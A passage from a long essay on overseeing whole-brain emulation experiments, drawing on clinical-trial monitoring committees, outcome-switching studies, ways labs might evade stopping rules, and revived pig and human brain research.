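Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a blog post about an NPR investigation, reports that at its last meeting, in December 1999, the committee decided the heart problems weren't serious enough to stop the trial. It asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait, but when the chair, Michael Weinblatt, insisted, the company agreed to analyse those reported by 10 February 2000. The cut-off for stomach problems was 9 March. Three of the 20 heart attacks among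 patients on Vioxx were therefore missing from the published paper. The paper's outside authors later replied that the original plan had not included an analysis of heart problems.

The committee was also less independent than it should have been. Merck had appointed Weinblatt, and he and his wife owned $73,000 of its stock. Soon after agreeing to the cut-off, while some patients were still taking their pills, he signed a contract to advise the company for $5,000 a day. A Merck employee attended the committee's private sessions and wrote the minutes. Weinblatt said he had used his own medical judgement throughout and that the committee had finished its work before he took the contract.

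Curt Furberg, who compiled the case histories with DeMets, thought in retrospect that the trial should have ended early. The committee's defence was that it couldn't tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, although Furberg pointed out that there was no evidence that naproxen protects the heart. This was a real scientific question, but it mattered much less to the patients. If the difference was real, people on Vioxx would have had fewer heart attacks on naproxen either way, and the committee only had to weigh that against the stomach problems Vioxx was meant to prevent. A committee watching an emulation should likewise weigh a distress marker without waiting for someone to explain it.

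AstraZeneca's dispute with its committee was about what the company told the public. In March 2021 the company announced that its covid vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The committee wrote to the company that same night. It complained that the company had chosen the figure "most favorable for the study" over the most recent and complete one, according to Fortune (2021), which relied on a copy obtained by The Washington Post.

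The committee had seen the full data before the company did. Exchanges between a monitoring committee and a company normally stay confidential, as The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* notes. This one became public because the committee also informed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a US government agency, which issued a statement urging the company to provide its latest data. AstraZeneca agreed the same day, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*.

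The company had a reasonable defence. HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021) reports that the company's figure came from an interim analysis, specified in advance, with a cut-off of 17 February. According to BloombergQuint, its team had looked at the later, unverified cases and thought they would make almost no difference. The company then checked 49 more cases in two days, work that normally takes weeks, and lowered the figure to 76%, a statistically insignificant change. The original figure was nearly right, but the public should have been told it might change, as the committee had argued. The committee got its way within days, but only because a government agency was willing to make the complaint public.

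In the third case, the sponsor stopped a trial and the committee had no say. ADAPT tested whether naproxen or a newer painkiller, celecoxib, could prevent Alzheimer's disease. The trial ended in December 2004, days after another trial had linked celecoxib to heart problems. The director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) said the investigators had made the decision to stop. The cardiologist Steven Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, argues that NIH officials made it after looking at the interim results themselves, without a scheduled committee review.

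Heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease were 1.57 times as frequent on naproxen as on placebo, with a plausible range of 0.87 to 2.81. That corresponds to a Z of about 1.5, well short of any boundary described earlier. A broader count that added heart failure and brief, stroke-like attacks was only marginally significant. The NIH nevertheless issued a public warning, and worried patients called their doctors. In a later analysis of 23 studies of such painkillers, naproxen's relative risk was 0.97, which suggests no harm. Nissen thinks the committee should have publicly disowned the decision.

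No sponsor in these disputes rejected a recommendation to stop. Such refusals may be rare, or they may stay secret, like most of a committee's work. Binding power would not have helped the VIGOR patients, because their committee chose to continue the trial. It might have kept ADAPT going if the NIH had needed the committee's agreement to stop.

### Binding power over an emulation

A committee's decision should probably be binding for emulations even if it isn't for drug trials. This is an inference from those trials, and nobody has tried it. A mistaken halt would be easier to reverse in an emulation. ADAPT could hardly have resumed after its false alarm, because the patients had heard the warning and stopped their treatment, but a laboratory could resume a run from its snapshot the next morning, provided that halting is harmless. The laboratory would also feel less pressure than a drug company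 to follow a committee's advice, since it needs no regulator's approval.

Anyone close to the run should be able to halt it at once, but only the committee should be able to restart it. An overcautious or hostile person could halt the run repeatedly, so the charter should give the committee a deadline, perhaps two days, to decide after each halt whether to restart it.

Sandberg has suggested encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware to protect emulated people from abuse. The same tools could enforce a committee's decision to stop a run. The laboratory would encrypt every snapshot, and the committee would hold one of the keys needed to resume the run. This would not stop a dishonest laboratory from making an unencrypted copy beforehand.

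Binding power would also give the laboratory more reason to choose friendly members. DeMets told NPR that in clinical trials, either the sponsor or the steering committee chooses the members, and both have to agree on them. The FDA's 2006 guidance said that members should "generally" have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor. The 2024 draft drops "generally" and extends the rule to financial relationships with direct competitors, with an exception for the members' fees.

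Independent experts would be even harder to find than they are in medicine. Very few people can interpret the activity of a whole-brain model, and many of them, like Shiu at Eon, work for or with the organisations that build such models. A committee could instead reserve its votes for veterinarians and for neuroscientists who study distress in live animals, and ask the builders to explain the model in the open session.

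### Other possible holders of the power

Several other people and organisations could stop a run. The table compares what they can see, how fast they can act, what they gain if the run continues, and who can overrule them. The entries are inferences, because nobody has yet had to assign these powers for a real emulation.

| Who | What they can see | Speed | Gain from continuing | Who can overrule them |
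| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigator | Everything, including the aim of the experiment | Minutes | Results, papers, a career | The head of the laboratory |
| Outside committee | All the logs, if the charter says so | Days, or months between regular meetings | Little beyond fees | The sponsor, if the committee only advises |
| Duty officer | The distress marker and logs, live | Minutes | Little, if the committee employs the officer | The committee |
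| Computing provider | How much computing the customer uses | Seconds, once it decides | Rent for the machines | The courts, or a customer who moves elsewhere |
| Funder | Progress reports | Weeks | Credit, or a return on its money | Nobody, though the laboratory may find another funder |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Days to months | Little | The courts and the legislature |
| The emulation | Its own experience, if it has any | At once, if somebody builds it a way to ask | Perhaps its own existence | Anyone who controls the machine |

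The duty officer would cover the time between committee meetings, as the coordinating centre did in the arrhythmia trial. Round-the-clock cover would take at least five officers working ordinary weeks. Even with full cover, an officer would react too slowly to a problem in a fast emulation, so a program would have to halt the run and then call the officer.

A computing provider could stop a run faster than anyone else outside the laboratory, but it usually wouldn't know what the program was doing. To judge distress it would have to inspect its customers' files, and few customers would accept that. Cutting the power without warning could also lose everything since the last snapshot. The provider is better placed to enforce a general rule, such as refusing to rent machines for a mouse emulation unless its operators can name their committee. A funder could likewise make a committee a condition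 of its grant, as NINDS does for trials, but it would probably learn of a bad run too late to stop it.

Regulators could have the strongest powers, but they may have none that apply to the emulation. In *Moral limits of brain organoid research*, Koplin and Savulescu (2019) found a similar gap in the rules for brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. Australian and American rules protected the people who donated the cells but did not consider the organoid's welfare. The law might likewise protect the person whose brain a laboratory scanned but not the emulation. Regulators could close this gap without first settling what consciousness is. Koplin and Savulescu would restrict research once an organoid resembles a fetal brain at 20 weeks, although some estimates put the start of consciousness at around 25 weeks.

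Unlike an emulated mouse, an emulated person could ask for a halt, and the request would probably be better evidence of distress than any marker. But the operators could ignore the request, or alter the person so that they never made it.

### Competing protectors or one authority

Chomanski opposes putting any single body in charge of protecting emulations. He argues that an emulation is less vulnerable if several independent people can provide what it needs and each has less freedom to withhold it. Under a single authority, it would depend on one protector, however good that protector's intentions.

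Chomanski considers what a central authority would have to do. It might license the people who want to create emulations. But if licences brought money or prestige, people would try to gain influence over the office that granted them, and its decisions might come to serve them instead of the emulations. The authority would also have to watch for abuse and punish it, as child-protection services do. Chomanski cites several studies that found no effect of compulsory reporting and official investigations on children's wellbeing. He expects emulations to fare worse, because parents usually have a special bond with their children and the makers of emulations probably won't have one with theirs.

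Chomanski doubts that citizens in a democracy would challenge the authority's decisions, as some political philosophers would rely on them to do. Most voters know little about even basic policy, and following how well a government treats emulations would be hard and time-consuming. He therefore prefers protection agencies that compete for emulated people as paying customers. An agency would have a reason to look for badly protected emulations, since each would be a potential client, and he suggests that agencies might even find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use.

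This depends on the emulation choosing its own protector. If the laboratory chose, it would prefer a lenient one, and protectors that relied on its fees would have a reason to be lenient. Chomanski concedes that some governments might also compete for research by narrowing their definition of abuse, and says he isn't sure how to solve this.

An emulated person might not be able to leave a bad protector. Unlike an emigrant, an emulation that moved to a new host might leave a copy of itself with the old one, and that copy would be as vulnerable as before.

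His evidence is also weaker than it looks, because studies that find child-protection services ineffective don't show that competing private agencies would do better. In medicine, a central regulator is part of the reason sponsors take their committees seriously.

Chomanski's worry about depending on one protector still stands, but a laboratory could address it without a market. The committee, the duty officer and the funder could each have the power to halt a run, and resuming it could require all three to agree. The laboratory then couldn't keep a run going by winning over only one of them. The AstraZeneca committee had a similar safeguard, because it could turn to a government agency when the company got its figures wrong. Giving three parties this power would cause more false alarms. If each had an independent 5% chance of mistakenly halting a harmless run, about 14% of harmless runs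 would stop at least once. That seems acceptable if each halt lasts a day.

### Copies outside the laboratory

None of these arrangements binds someone who has the same files and works elsewhere. After Janelia released the male fly map in September, hobbyists soon had versions of the fly playing Beat Saber and Doom on their own machines. Mineault describes others who put a fly into Minecraft, used one to control a robot or launched joke cryptocurrencies, as people on the social network X tried to outdo each other. Even if Janelia had appointed a committee before the release, with binding power over every run on its own computers, that committee could not have halted any of these runs and might not have known about most of them. Mineault was happy to see the public playing with real science, and since these models probably feel nothing, there is no reason to think that anyone got hurt.

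If a laboratory published a working snapshot of a mouse brain, a researcher whose experiment the committee had refused could download it and run it under a less strict committee, or under none. But open data has been very useful to neuroscience, so keeping everything secret would be a serious loss. As a compromise, the laboratory could publish the wiring map but keep the full snapshot, with its learned connection strengths and internal states, on its own machines. Outside researchers could run experiments on it remotely, under the same committee and the same stopping rules. Others could still try to add the missing parts to the public map, but that would take far more skill and money than connecting an emulated fly to a video game.

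## How stopping criteria are kept from changing after results are seen

Even a committee with binding power can only enforce the rule it has, and a laboratory that wants to finish its experiment may try to change the rule. A researcher who sees a distress marker cross its threshold in a run that otherwise looks fine may sincerely conclude that the threshold was too low. Clinical trials have a similar problem with the outcomes they report. Investigators who planned to compare deaths and found no difference may notice that fewer patients on the drug were hospitalized, and report that as the main result. Trialists have developed several safeguards against such changes, but these work only moderately well.

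### The safeguards in a trial

Investigators are supposed to enter a trial in a public registry before enrolling anyone. The registry date-stamps the entry, which lists the outcomes they will measure. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, opened in 2000, and in 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made registration before enrolment a condition of publication. The registry keeps old versions of each entry, so anyone can look up what the investigators planned on a given date.

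The protocol and the analysis plan set out the stopping criteria in detail. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials (ICH E9)*, the international guideline that Lewis (1999) introduced, calls for sponsors to fix a trial's design and the main features of its analysis in a protocol before the trial begins. NINDS also asks for the analysis plan to give the timing of each interim analysis, its effect on the false-positive rate and any rule for stopping. The full analysis plan often comes later, and advice differs on how late it can be. *Statistical Data Analysis*, a British guide for trial organisers, advises finalising it before unblinding, when they learn who received which treatment. ENCePP's *Statistical analyses*, European guidance on drug-safety research, favours writing it before anyone has looked informally at data that might sway their opinions.

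The committee's charter also fixes its procedures in advance. According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA recommended in its 2024 draft guidance that every member document their agreement to the charter before any interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols.

The committee and its statistician keep the interim comparison between groups to themselves. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) warns that even figures for all patients combined can be informative. If investigators expected 10% of the placebo group to die, and 7% of all patients have died so far, they can guess that the drug is working. The agency therefore recommends giving these totals only to people who need them to run the trial. FDA staff also generally stay blind to the interim results, so that these cannot influence their view of proposed protocol changes.

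Sponsors can still amend a protocol, but they have to leave a record. At NINDS, the institute's director of clinical research, the ethics boards and, for unapproved drugs, the FDA must approve an amendment recommended by the committee before it takes effect. CONSORT, the standard for reporting trials, requires investigators to report in the published paper any outcome they changed after the trial began, and to explain why. If a sponsor cites interim data as a reason for an amendment, the FDA typically asks to see the same data, which show what the sponsor knew at the time.

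### How often investigators keep to their plans

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), a study by Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford, tested whether published trials match their plans. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, the team listed the outcomes that the investigators had fixed before it began, using the protocol if they could get one and the registry if not, and searched the published report for each outcome. A second researcher and a senior academic then checked the result. The whole process took between one and seven hours per trial. If the investigators had changed an outcome and said so, the team counted it as correct.

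The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The investigators had planned 97 primary outcomes, the main results on which a trial is judged, and reported 76% of them as primary outcomes. They had also planned 818 secondary outcomes and reported 55% of them. They added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. The team wrote a correction letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

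Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones, and that no trial is perfectly designed from the start. This is true, but the team had asked only that investigators declare their changes. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol, but doing so can take up to seven hours.

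Some of the investigators raised a better objection in replies that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed in a companion paper. One group had measured patients' depression and anxiety on several dates, and complained that the team counted each date as a separate outcome. CONSORT supports this way of counting, but it gave that one trial 21 undeclared outcomes, so the total of 365 mixes trivial lapses with serious ones. The team chose not to judge whether any discrepancy changed a trial's conclusions. The 87% therefore measures how often investigators departed from their plans without saying so, and the share of trials that misled anyone is probably much lower. The team was also not neutral, because it was judging replies to its own letters.

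*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 89 articles, nearly all of them about medicine, and estimated that 29–37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50–75% in a secondary one. Many of the articles didn't record whether the investigators had disclosed the change, so these figures include some disclosed changes. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* checked for disclosure in 101 trials. In 23 of them the investigators had switched a primary outcome, and none of the 23 papers mentioned it. Investigators had also registered 49 of the 101 trials late, which defeats much of the purpose of registration.

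### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for signs that registration changes results in 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded all of them, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had been registered before publication, only 2 (8%) did.

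Kaplan and Irvin favour the explanation that investigators could once choose their best result after seeing the data, and that registration stopped them. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, nearly half of the trials might have looked like successes, close to the earlier rate.

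Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot show cause, and there are good reasons to agree. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an effect. The institute had also become directly involved in most of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin also count a trial as registered if it was registered before publication. According to the paper's start dates, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their investigators could hardly have registered there at the outset.

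The type of outcome changed too. Ten of the 17 successful early trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which a drug can improve more easily than it can prevent deaths. Only 4 of the 25 later trials used such a measure. This explains only part of the fall, because the success rate also dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes.

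The best counterexample comes from acupuncture research. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* compared 169 trials and found significant results in 53% of the registered ones and 56% of the unregistered ones, a difference that chance easily explains. Registration may do little when nobody checks the entries against the papers. A public institute with experienced statisticians would also probably take a registered outcome more seriously than a small trial team would.

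I think a dated public plan makes changes detectable, which deters some people from making them. These studies are about outcomes, and none of them looked at whether committees keep to their stopping boundaries. But committees work in private, so outsiders would find a changed boundary even harder to notice than a changed outcome.

### Why committees may depart from their rules

Trialists mostly reject rigid stopping rules, mainly because nobody can list every possible harm in advance. The FDA gives the example of a large trial of hormone replacement therapy whose organisers planned specifically to watch for breast cancer because they had reason to expect it. Other harms come as a surprise, so the agency wants committees to see summaries of every kind of side effect, not only those on a list. It also doesn't oblige them to stop a trial when the results cross a boundary, for example if a serious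 side effect begins to appear just as the drug passes its boundary for benefit.

NINDS says its committees frequently need to modify the interim analysis plan, for instance because fewer patients than expected have had a heart attack or another event the trial is counting. It still wants a carefully considered plan at the outset, because any later departure can damage the trial's credibility.

If a committee stops a trial for benefit before the results reach the pre-set boundary, the trial no longer controls the false-positive rate, and doctors may adopt a useless drug. Departing from the rule to stop for unexpected harm is less risky, and regulators accept weaker evidence for it.

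Whether a mid-trial change biases the result also depends on what the people making it have seen. Suppose that halfway through a drug trial, new research suggests counting strokes instead of heart attacks. If the drug does nothing and the people who make the switch know none of the results, the chance of a false positive stays at 5%, because their choice doesn't depend on which outcome looks better. If they have seen both results and choose the better one, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, assuming that the two outcomes are unrelated. The written amendment could be identical in both cases, so a reader can tell them apart only from a record of who had seen which results.

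The FDA wants the trial's leaders, who haven't seen the results, to propose any change to what the trial measures. The monitoring committee has seen the results, so it should propose only changes needed for safety.

Trial researchers still disagree about whether they need to declare changes made before they see unblinded data. The investigators in PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, told Goldacre and colleagues that signing their analysis plan before anyone unblinded the data was enough. Goldacre's team replied that CONSORT requires investigators to declare any change made after the trial begins. The investigators are right that a truly blind change does not inflate the false-positive rate. But readers have only their word that it was blind, and they could have declared it in one sentence of the paper.

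### Three ways round a rule for an emulation

None of these sources discusses emulation, so what follows is inference. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a small early trial with no control group, where the FDA accepts that the investigators see the results as they arrive. The agency suggests a committee may still be useful there, especially if the investigator also makes the product. An emulation laboratory would usually have made the emulation it studies, and its investigators would see far more than a doctor does.

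Experimenters can read the emulation's whole state at any moment, so they can never credibly claim to have changed a stopping threshold without seeing the results. They can also raise the threshold and call it recalibration. This will sometimes be correct, because a threshold based on a few undisturbed runs may be too low, but the only people able to judge that are the experimenters who want it raised.

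The laboratory could also avoid the stopping rule by copying the emulation and starting it as a new project with a clean record. In the ten-run example, each marked run multiplies the running score by five, and the series stops when the score reaches 20. If the laboratory started a new project after every marked run, the score would never exceed five.

The simplest way to evade the stopping rule is to restore a snapshot from before the marker appeared and try again. Suppose the laboratory is running the same series of ten runs, the committee will stop the series at the second marked run, and the marker's true rate is 25% of runs. When a run halts, a researcher restores the snapshot from the start of the run, changes the random numbers that drive the emulation's background activity, because an exact repeat would give the same result, and starts again. He reruns it up to twice and records only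 the last attempt, perhaps with a note that the earlier ones had a technical fault.

An entry in the record is then marked only if all three attempts were marked. If the attempts are independent, this has a probability of 0.25³, or 1.6%. For ten runs:

- no marked entries: 0.984¹⁰ ≈ 0.854
- exactly one: 10 × 0.0156 × 0.984⁹ ≈ 0.136
- the committee stops the series: 1 − 0.854 − 0.136 ≈ 0.010, or 1%

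| What the laboratory does after a marked run | Chance that the series stops | Average number of marked attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts it and moves on, as the rule intends | 75.6% | 1.7 |
| Reruns once and records the last attempt | 12.6% | 3.0 |
| Reruns up to twice and records the last attempt | 1.0% | 3.3 |
| Reruns as often as it likes, but counts every marked attempt | 80.3% | 1.7 |

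With up to two reruns allowed for each run, the committee would see ten clean runs 85% of the time, even though the emulation would have shown signs of distress more than three times on average. People dispute whether a rerun hurts the same subject again or a new one, but something may be suffering either way. The real figures would be less extreme, because attempts from the same snapshot are probably not independent. If the saved state already contains the problem, the distress marker will tend to reappear, and the researcher will have to use an earlier snapshot or make the experiment milder.

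Reruns can happen without bad intent. Programs crash, settings are sometimes wrong, and a researcher who believes the emulation feels nothing will see the reruns as routine.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is in the last row of the table. If the charter requires counting every marked attempt against the original protocol, whatever the laboratory calls the project, reruns no longer help the laboratory avoid a stop. The chance of stopping a harmful series is slightly higher than in the original design, because a laboratory that has to complete ten unmarked runs makes more attempts. For the same reason, the chance of stopping a harmless series, with a true rate of 5%, rises from 8.6% to 10.2%. An attempt that crashes without showing the marker does not count toward stopping, so the laboratory has no reason to hide it.

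Counting attempts requires a record that the laboratory can't secretly edit. Each log entry can include a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that altering one entry makes every later fingerprint wrong. If the laboratory sends the latest fingerprint to the committee every hour, the committee can detect any later change to earlier entries. But the log won't include a run that nobody entered. The company that rents out the computers might help detect these runs, because it knows how much computing the laboratory bought. Two unlogged reruns per marked run would need up to 31% more computing than the log accounts for. A busy laboratory could easily offer another explanation for the difference, so the difference would justify little more than asking questions.

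The laboratory should lodge its thresholds with an outside body, as trials register their outcomes, and every version should be kept. Thresholds described in words are open to interpretation. In one of the exchanges over Goldacre and colleagues' letters, editors at the *New England Journal* defended a paper by pointing to results from the fourth week of treatment, although the registered outcome was four weeks after treatment ended. An emulation laboratory could instead lodge the program that calculates the marker, which leaves much less to interpret. A computer could then compare the lodged program with the one in use at every run, which would avoid the hours of reading needed to check a trial. But publishing the program could let a laboratory see exactly how the marker works and adjust the emulation to stay just below the threshold, so it may be better to lodge the program with the committee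 alone.

That would work best if an outside party, in the role of a trial's independent statistician, also calculated the marker. The laboratory would send this party the emulation's state during the run and receive only an instruction to continue or halt. Investigators could still read the emulation's state, but they wouldn't know which features the marker used. This is the closest available option to blinding, though it would not last long, because after a few halts capable neuroscientists could probably work out what the marker was measuring.

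Trials already treat harm and benefit differently, and changes to the stopping rule could follow the same distinction. The laboratory could tighten the rule at any time but would need outside approval to loosen it. A new rule could count as tighter if it halts every run that the old one would have halted, at least as early. Adding a second marker while keeping the first always meets this test. Removing or replacing a marker might not, since a replacement could halt some runs earlier and others later, so either change would need outside approval. The reviewers could include a team that has seen only undisturbed runs, which would make their judgement about the threshold something like a blind one.

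If a stopping rule can only be made stricter, each scare would tighten it a little, and after several years it might halt nearly every run. The laboratory would then need the committee to agree to loosen it. If the committee always refused, the laboratory would have a strong reason to work somewhere else. Allowing only stricter rules also assumes that halting early is the cautious choice, which is true only if halting does the emulation no harm.

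None of these measures covers what happens before the rule exists. A laboratory could run the whole experiment on a private machine, find a level of stimulation that does not trigger the marker, and only then file its protocol and invite the committee in. The log would still be accurate. Investigators in medicine can do something similar by registering trials late, and about half of the colorectal cancer trials in the sample were registered late. The best protection would be to form the committee and start the log before anyone first switches on the emulation, but no journal or regulator yet has a reason to demand that.

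## Whether one emulation can supply the evidence a stopping rule needs

A stopping rule may fail to protect an emulation even if the laboratory files its threshold with outsiders and logs every run, because the marker the rule relies on may not track suffering. The arrhythmia trial's committee compared deaths in two groups of more than 700 people each, and death is easy to verify. A committee for an emulated mouse would have one subject, no second group, and a marker that nobody has checked against a suffering emulation, since as far as anyone knows there has never been one.

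A trial boundary also detects harm across a group of patients, whereas the emulation's committee has to decide whether one particular subject is suffering now. By April 1989 the arrhythmia committee knew that the drugs were killing people. It could not tell which of the 56 dead patients would have lived on placebo, but it did not need to. For the emulation's committee, the nearest practical precedent comes from teams that kept real brains working outside the body and had to agree beforehand on what would make them intervene.

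### Watching pig brains for signs of awareness

A team at Yale collected the heads of pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after the pigs died, the researchers connected each brain's arteries to a machine called BrainEx, which pumped a blood substitute through the brain in pulses for six hours and gradually warmed it from 25°C to 37°C. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019) reports results from 32 brains treated this way, out of about 300 that the project used. The team compared these with brains that received a simpler fluid, brains left at room temperature for ten hours, and brains processed an hour after death.

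The treated brains kept their structure, consumed oxygen and glucose, and reacted to a bacterial toxin. Neurons in slices the team later cut from them could still fire.

The researchers did not want awareness to return, so they watched for it with a BIS monitor, which anaesthetists use to judge how deeply a patient is unconscious, and a grid of 20 electrodes on the brain's surface. They kept a general anaesthetic ready. If organised activity had appeared across the brain, they would have given the anaesthetic and cooled the brain until the signal disappeared. According to Medical Xpress (2019), everyone involved had agreed in advance that no experiment with revived global activity could proceed without clear ethical standards and institutional oversight. The traces stayed flat, so the researchers did not need the anaesthetic.

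This stopping rule needed no statistics because a dead brain's trace is flat, so any organised activity is a departure from normal. An emulated mouse would be active from its first moment, and its committee would have to distinguish distress from other brain activity. The Yale researchers also held the anaesthetic themselves. The university's animal committee had decided that its oversight was unnecessary because the work involved no live animals.

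The main ethical reply, *Part-Revived Pig Brains Raise Slew of Ethical Quandaries*, appeared alongside the study in *Nature*. In it, Farahany, Greely and Giattino accept that the team broke no rules and did more than most would have done. But the fluid contained chemicals that dampen neural activity, and without them the electrodes might have detected some. PBS's *Scientists Partially Restore Function in Dead Pigs’ Brains* identifies one as lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, and reports that the researchers thought it unlikely to have masked organised activity. Vrselja and colleagues do acknowledge that the blockers may explain why neurons fired in rinsed slices while the whole brain stayed silent.

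Farahany and colleagues also think electrical activity is a poor test by itself, because it nearly always continues in people under general anaesthesia. They suggest stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex its response is. They would make anaesthetic compulsory in follow-up studies until researchers know more.

*The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*, a review, takes the flat trace as ruling out any recovery of consciousness, a firmer conclusion than *Nature*'s commentators drew. That is probably right for those 32 brains over those six hours, even if the blockers caused the flat trace, since a drug that suppresses all organised activity presumably suppresses whatever awareness depends on. But the trace can't show what the same brains would have done without the drugs, and it shows little about a healthy pig brain. Nair-Collins (2021), in *Evaluating the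 translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology*, points out that 37°C is normal for people but about two degrees too cold for pigs, and that a stunning device had injured every animal's brain before death.

A team in Guangzhou later tried to restore the activity that the Yale researchers were ready to suppress. In *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) perfused minipig brains with a fluid based on whole blood, sometimes with a liver in the same circuit. Alpha and beta waves, which they describe as signs of conscious activity, returned within an hour. The waves lasted the full six hours in all five brains with a liver attached, but vanished after three to five hours in four of the five without one.

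The waves also returned after 50 minutes without blood flow, but not after 240. That gives the Yale result some support, although the Guangzhou brains stayed warm during the delay while the Yale brains were kept on ice.

The paper's methods section mentions no plan to cool or anaesthetise a brain whose waves returned. The pigs had received anaesthetics before they died, and some may have remained in the blood. The Guangzhou team scored brains highest when beta waves were present, so it counted as success a signal that would have halted the Yale experiment. Both projects had gone through their institutions' review procedures. A committee for an emulation could face the same problem if the laboratory regards lifelike activity as proof that its model works.

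### Donated human brains under propofol

Vrselja now runs Bexorg, a company that grew out of the Yale work in 2021 and tests drugs on donated human brains. It had used more than 700 of them by June 2026, according to Blaze Media's *Disembodied human brains kept 'alive' for drug testing by controversial American startup* (2026), a hostile article that draws on a report in *Science*. Each brain spends about 24 hours on the machine before technicians cut it into hundreds of pieces. As an example of what this can offer patients, 24 Chasa's *На границата между живота и смъртта*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, describes a candidate drug for Parkinson's disease that worked in these brains at a twentieth of the dose mouse tests had predicted.

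Bexorg adds the anaesthetic propofol to the circulating fluid from the start, rather than keeping an anaesthetic ready. This is close to what Farahany and colleagues had asked for. The Yale team never gave the 2019 pig brains an anaesthetic, although Pierre-Marie Lledo, a neuroscientist at the Institut Pasteur, implies in *Neither alive nor dead* that it did.

Brendan Parent, a bioethicist at NYU Langone Health who sits on Bexorg's board, told *Science* that the brains are "already almost devoid" of the coordinated firing that even minimal consciousness needs. *This Week In Science* (2026), in Imperial College's student newspaper *Felix*, reports that the company's ethics board concludes from the weak firing and the propofol together that the brains are not conscious. The company makes a stronger claim, quoted in OKDiario's *In the U.S., scientists are keeping human brains "alive" outside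 the body*, that perfusion "can never bring the research brain back to consciousness."

Parent's "almost" seems better supported than the company's "never". The Guangzhou experiments suggest that recovery depends heavily on how long a brain has gone without blood, and Bexorg's brains have usually gone for hours, so there is good reason to expect very little recovery. But that expectation is based on current methods, which the company is trying to improve. Lledo reports that it hopes to keep brains going for up to two weeks.

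Parent sits on the board, so he is not independent in the sense trialists use, though that does not make him wrong. Outside checks may also be limited. Christine Grady, who heads the bioethics department at the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health, told KQED in 2019 that there are "many fewer restrictions" on human tissue in a laboratory once the person has died.

Long and Resnik (2025), in *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, recommend keeping a resuscitated brain under constant anaesthesia and performing a cingulotomy, an operation that destroys a small area involved in making pain unpleasant. In short experiments they would also consider opioids, to prevent feelings of isolation or boredom. They argue that precautions that are easy to take make sense even if the theories of consciousness behind them are unlikely. They see a weakness in relying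 on anaesthesia alone, because the brain may develop tolerance to the drug and, without a body or voice, could regain awareness without anyone noticing.

Constant anaesthesia limits what researchers can learn. Lledo notes that it probably changes blood flow in the brain and prevents researchers from seeing whether a new drug causes seizures. Bexorg can accept this because the diseases it studies mostly do not depend on electrical activity. A laboratory studying fear in an emulated mouse could not use constant anaesthesia, because it would remove the fear, so the laboratory would have to rely on detecting distress.

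### Awareness during surgery

The best evidence on detecting unwanted experience from brain activity comes from surgery. Occasionally a patient under general anaesthesia is aware and remembers it afterwards. The BIS monitor that the Yale team used is meant to help prevent this. It converts electrical activity at the forehead into a number from 0 (no detectable activity) to 100 (fully awake). Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60.

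Michael Avidan and colleagues at Washington University in St Louis tested the monitor in B-Unaware, a trial they published in 2008. They randomly assigned 2,000 patients at high risk of awareness to two groups. Anaesthetists kept the BIS number between 40 and 60 in one group, and kept the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath within a set range in the other. Interviewers who did not know the patient's group asked three times over the following month what the patient remembered.

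Two of the 967 patients assessed in the BIS group had definitely been aware, as had two of the 974 in the gas group. The BIS number had gone above 60 in only one of these four cases, and the gas concentration had fallen below its range in three.

The same group then ran a larger trial, BAG-RECALL, at three hospitals and published the results in 2011. It enrolled 6,041 high-risk patients, and an alarm sounded whenever the BIS number or the gas concentration left its range.

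| Trial | Method | Patients interviewed | Definitely aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-Unaware | BIS monitor | 967 | 2 (0.21%) |
| B-Unaware | Gas concentration | 974 | 2 (0.21%) |
| BAG-RECALL | BIS monitor | 2,861 | 7 (0.24%) |
| BAG-RECALL | Gas concentration | 2,852 | 2 (0.07%) |

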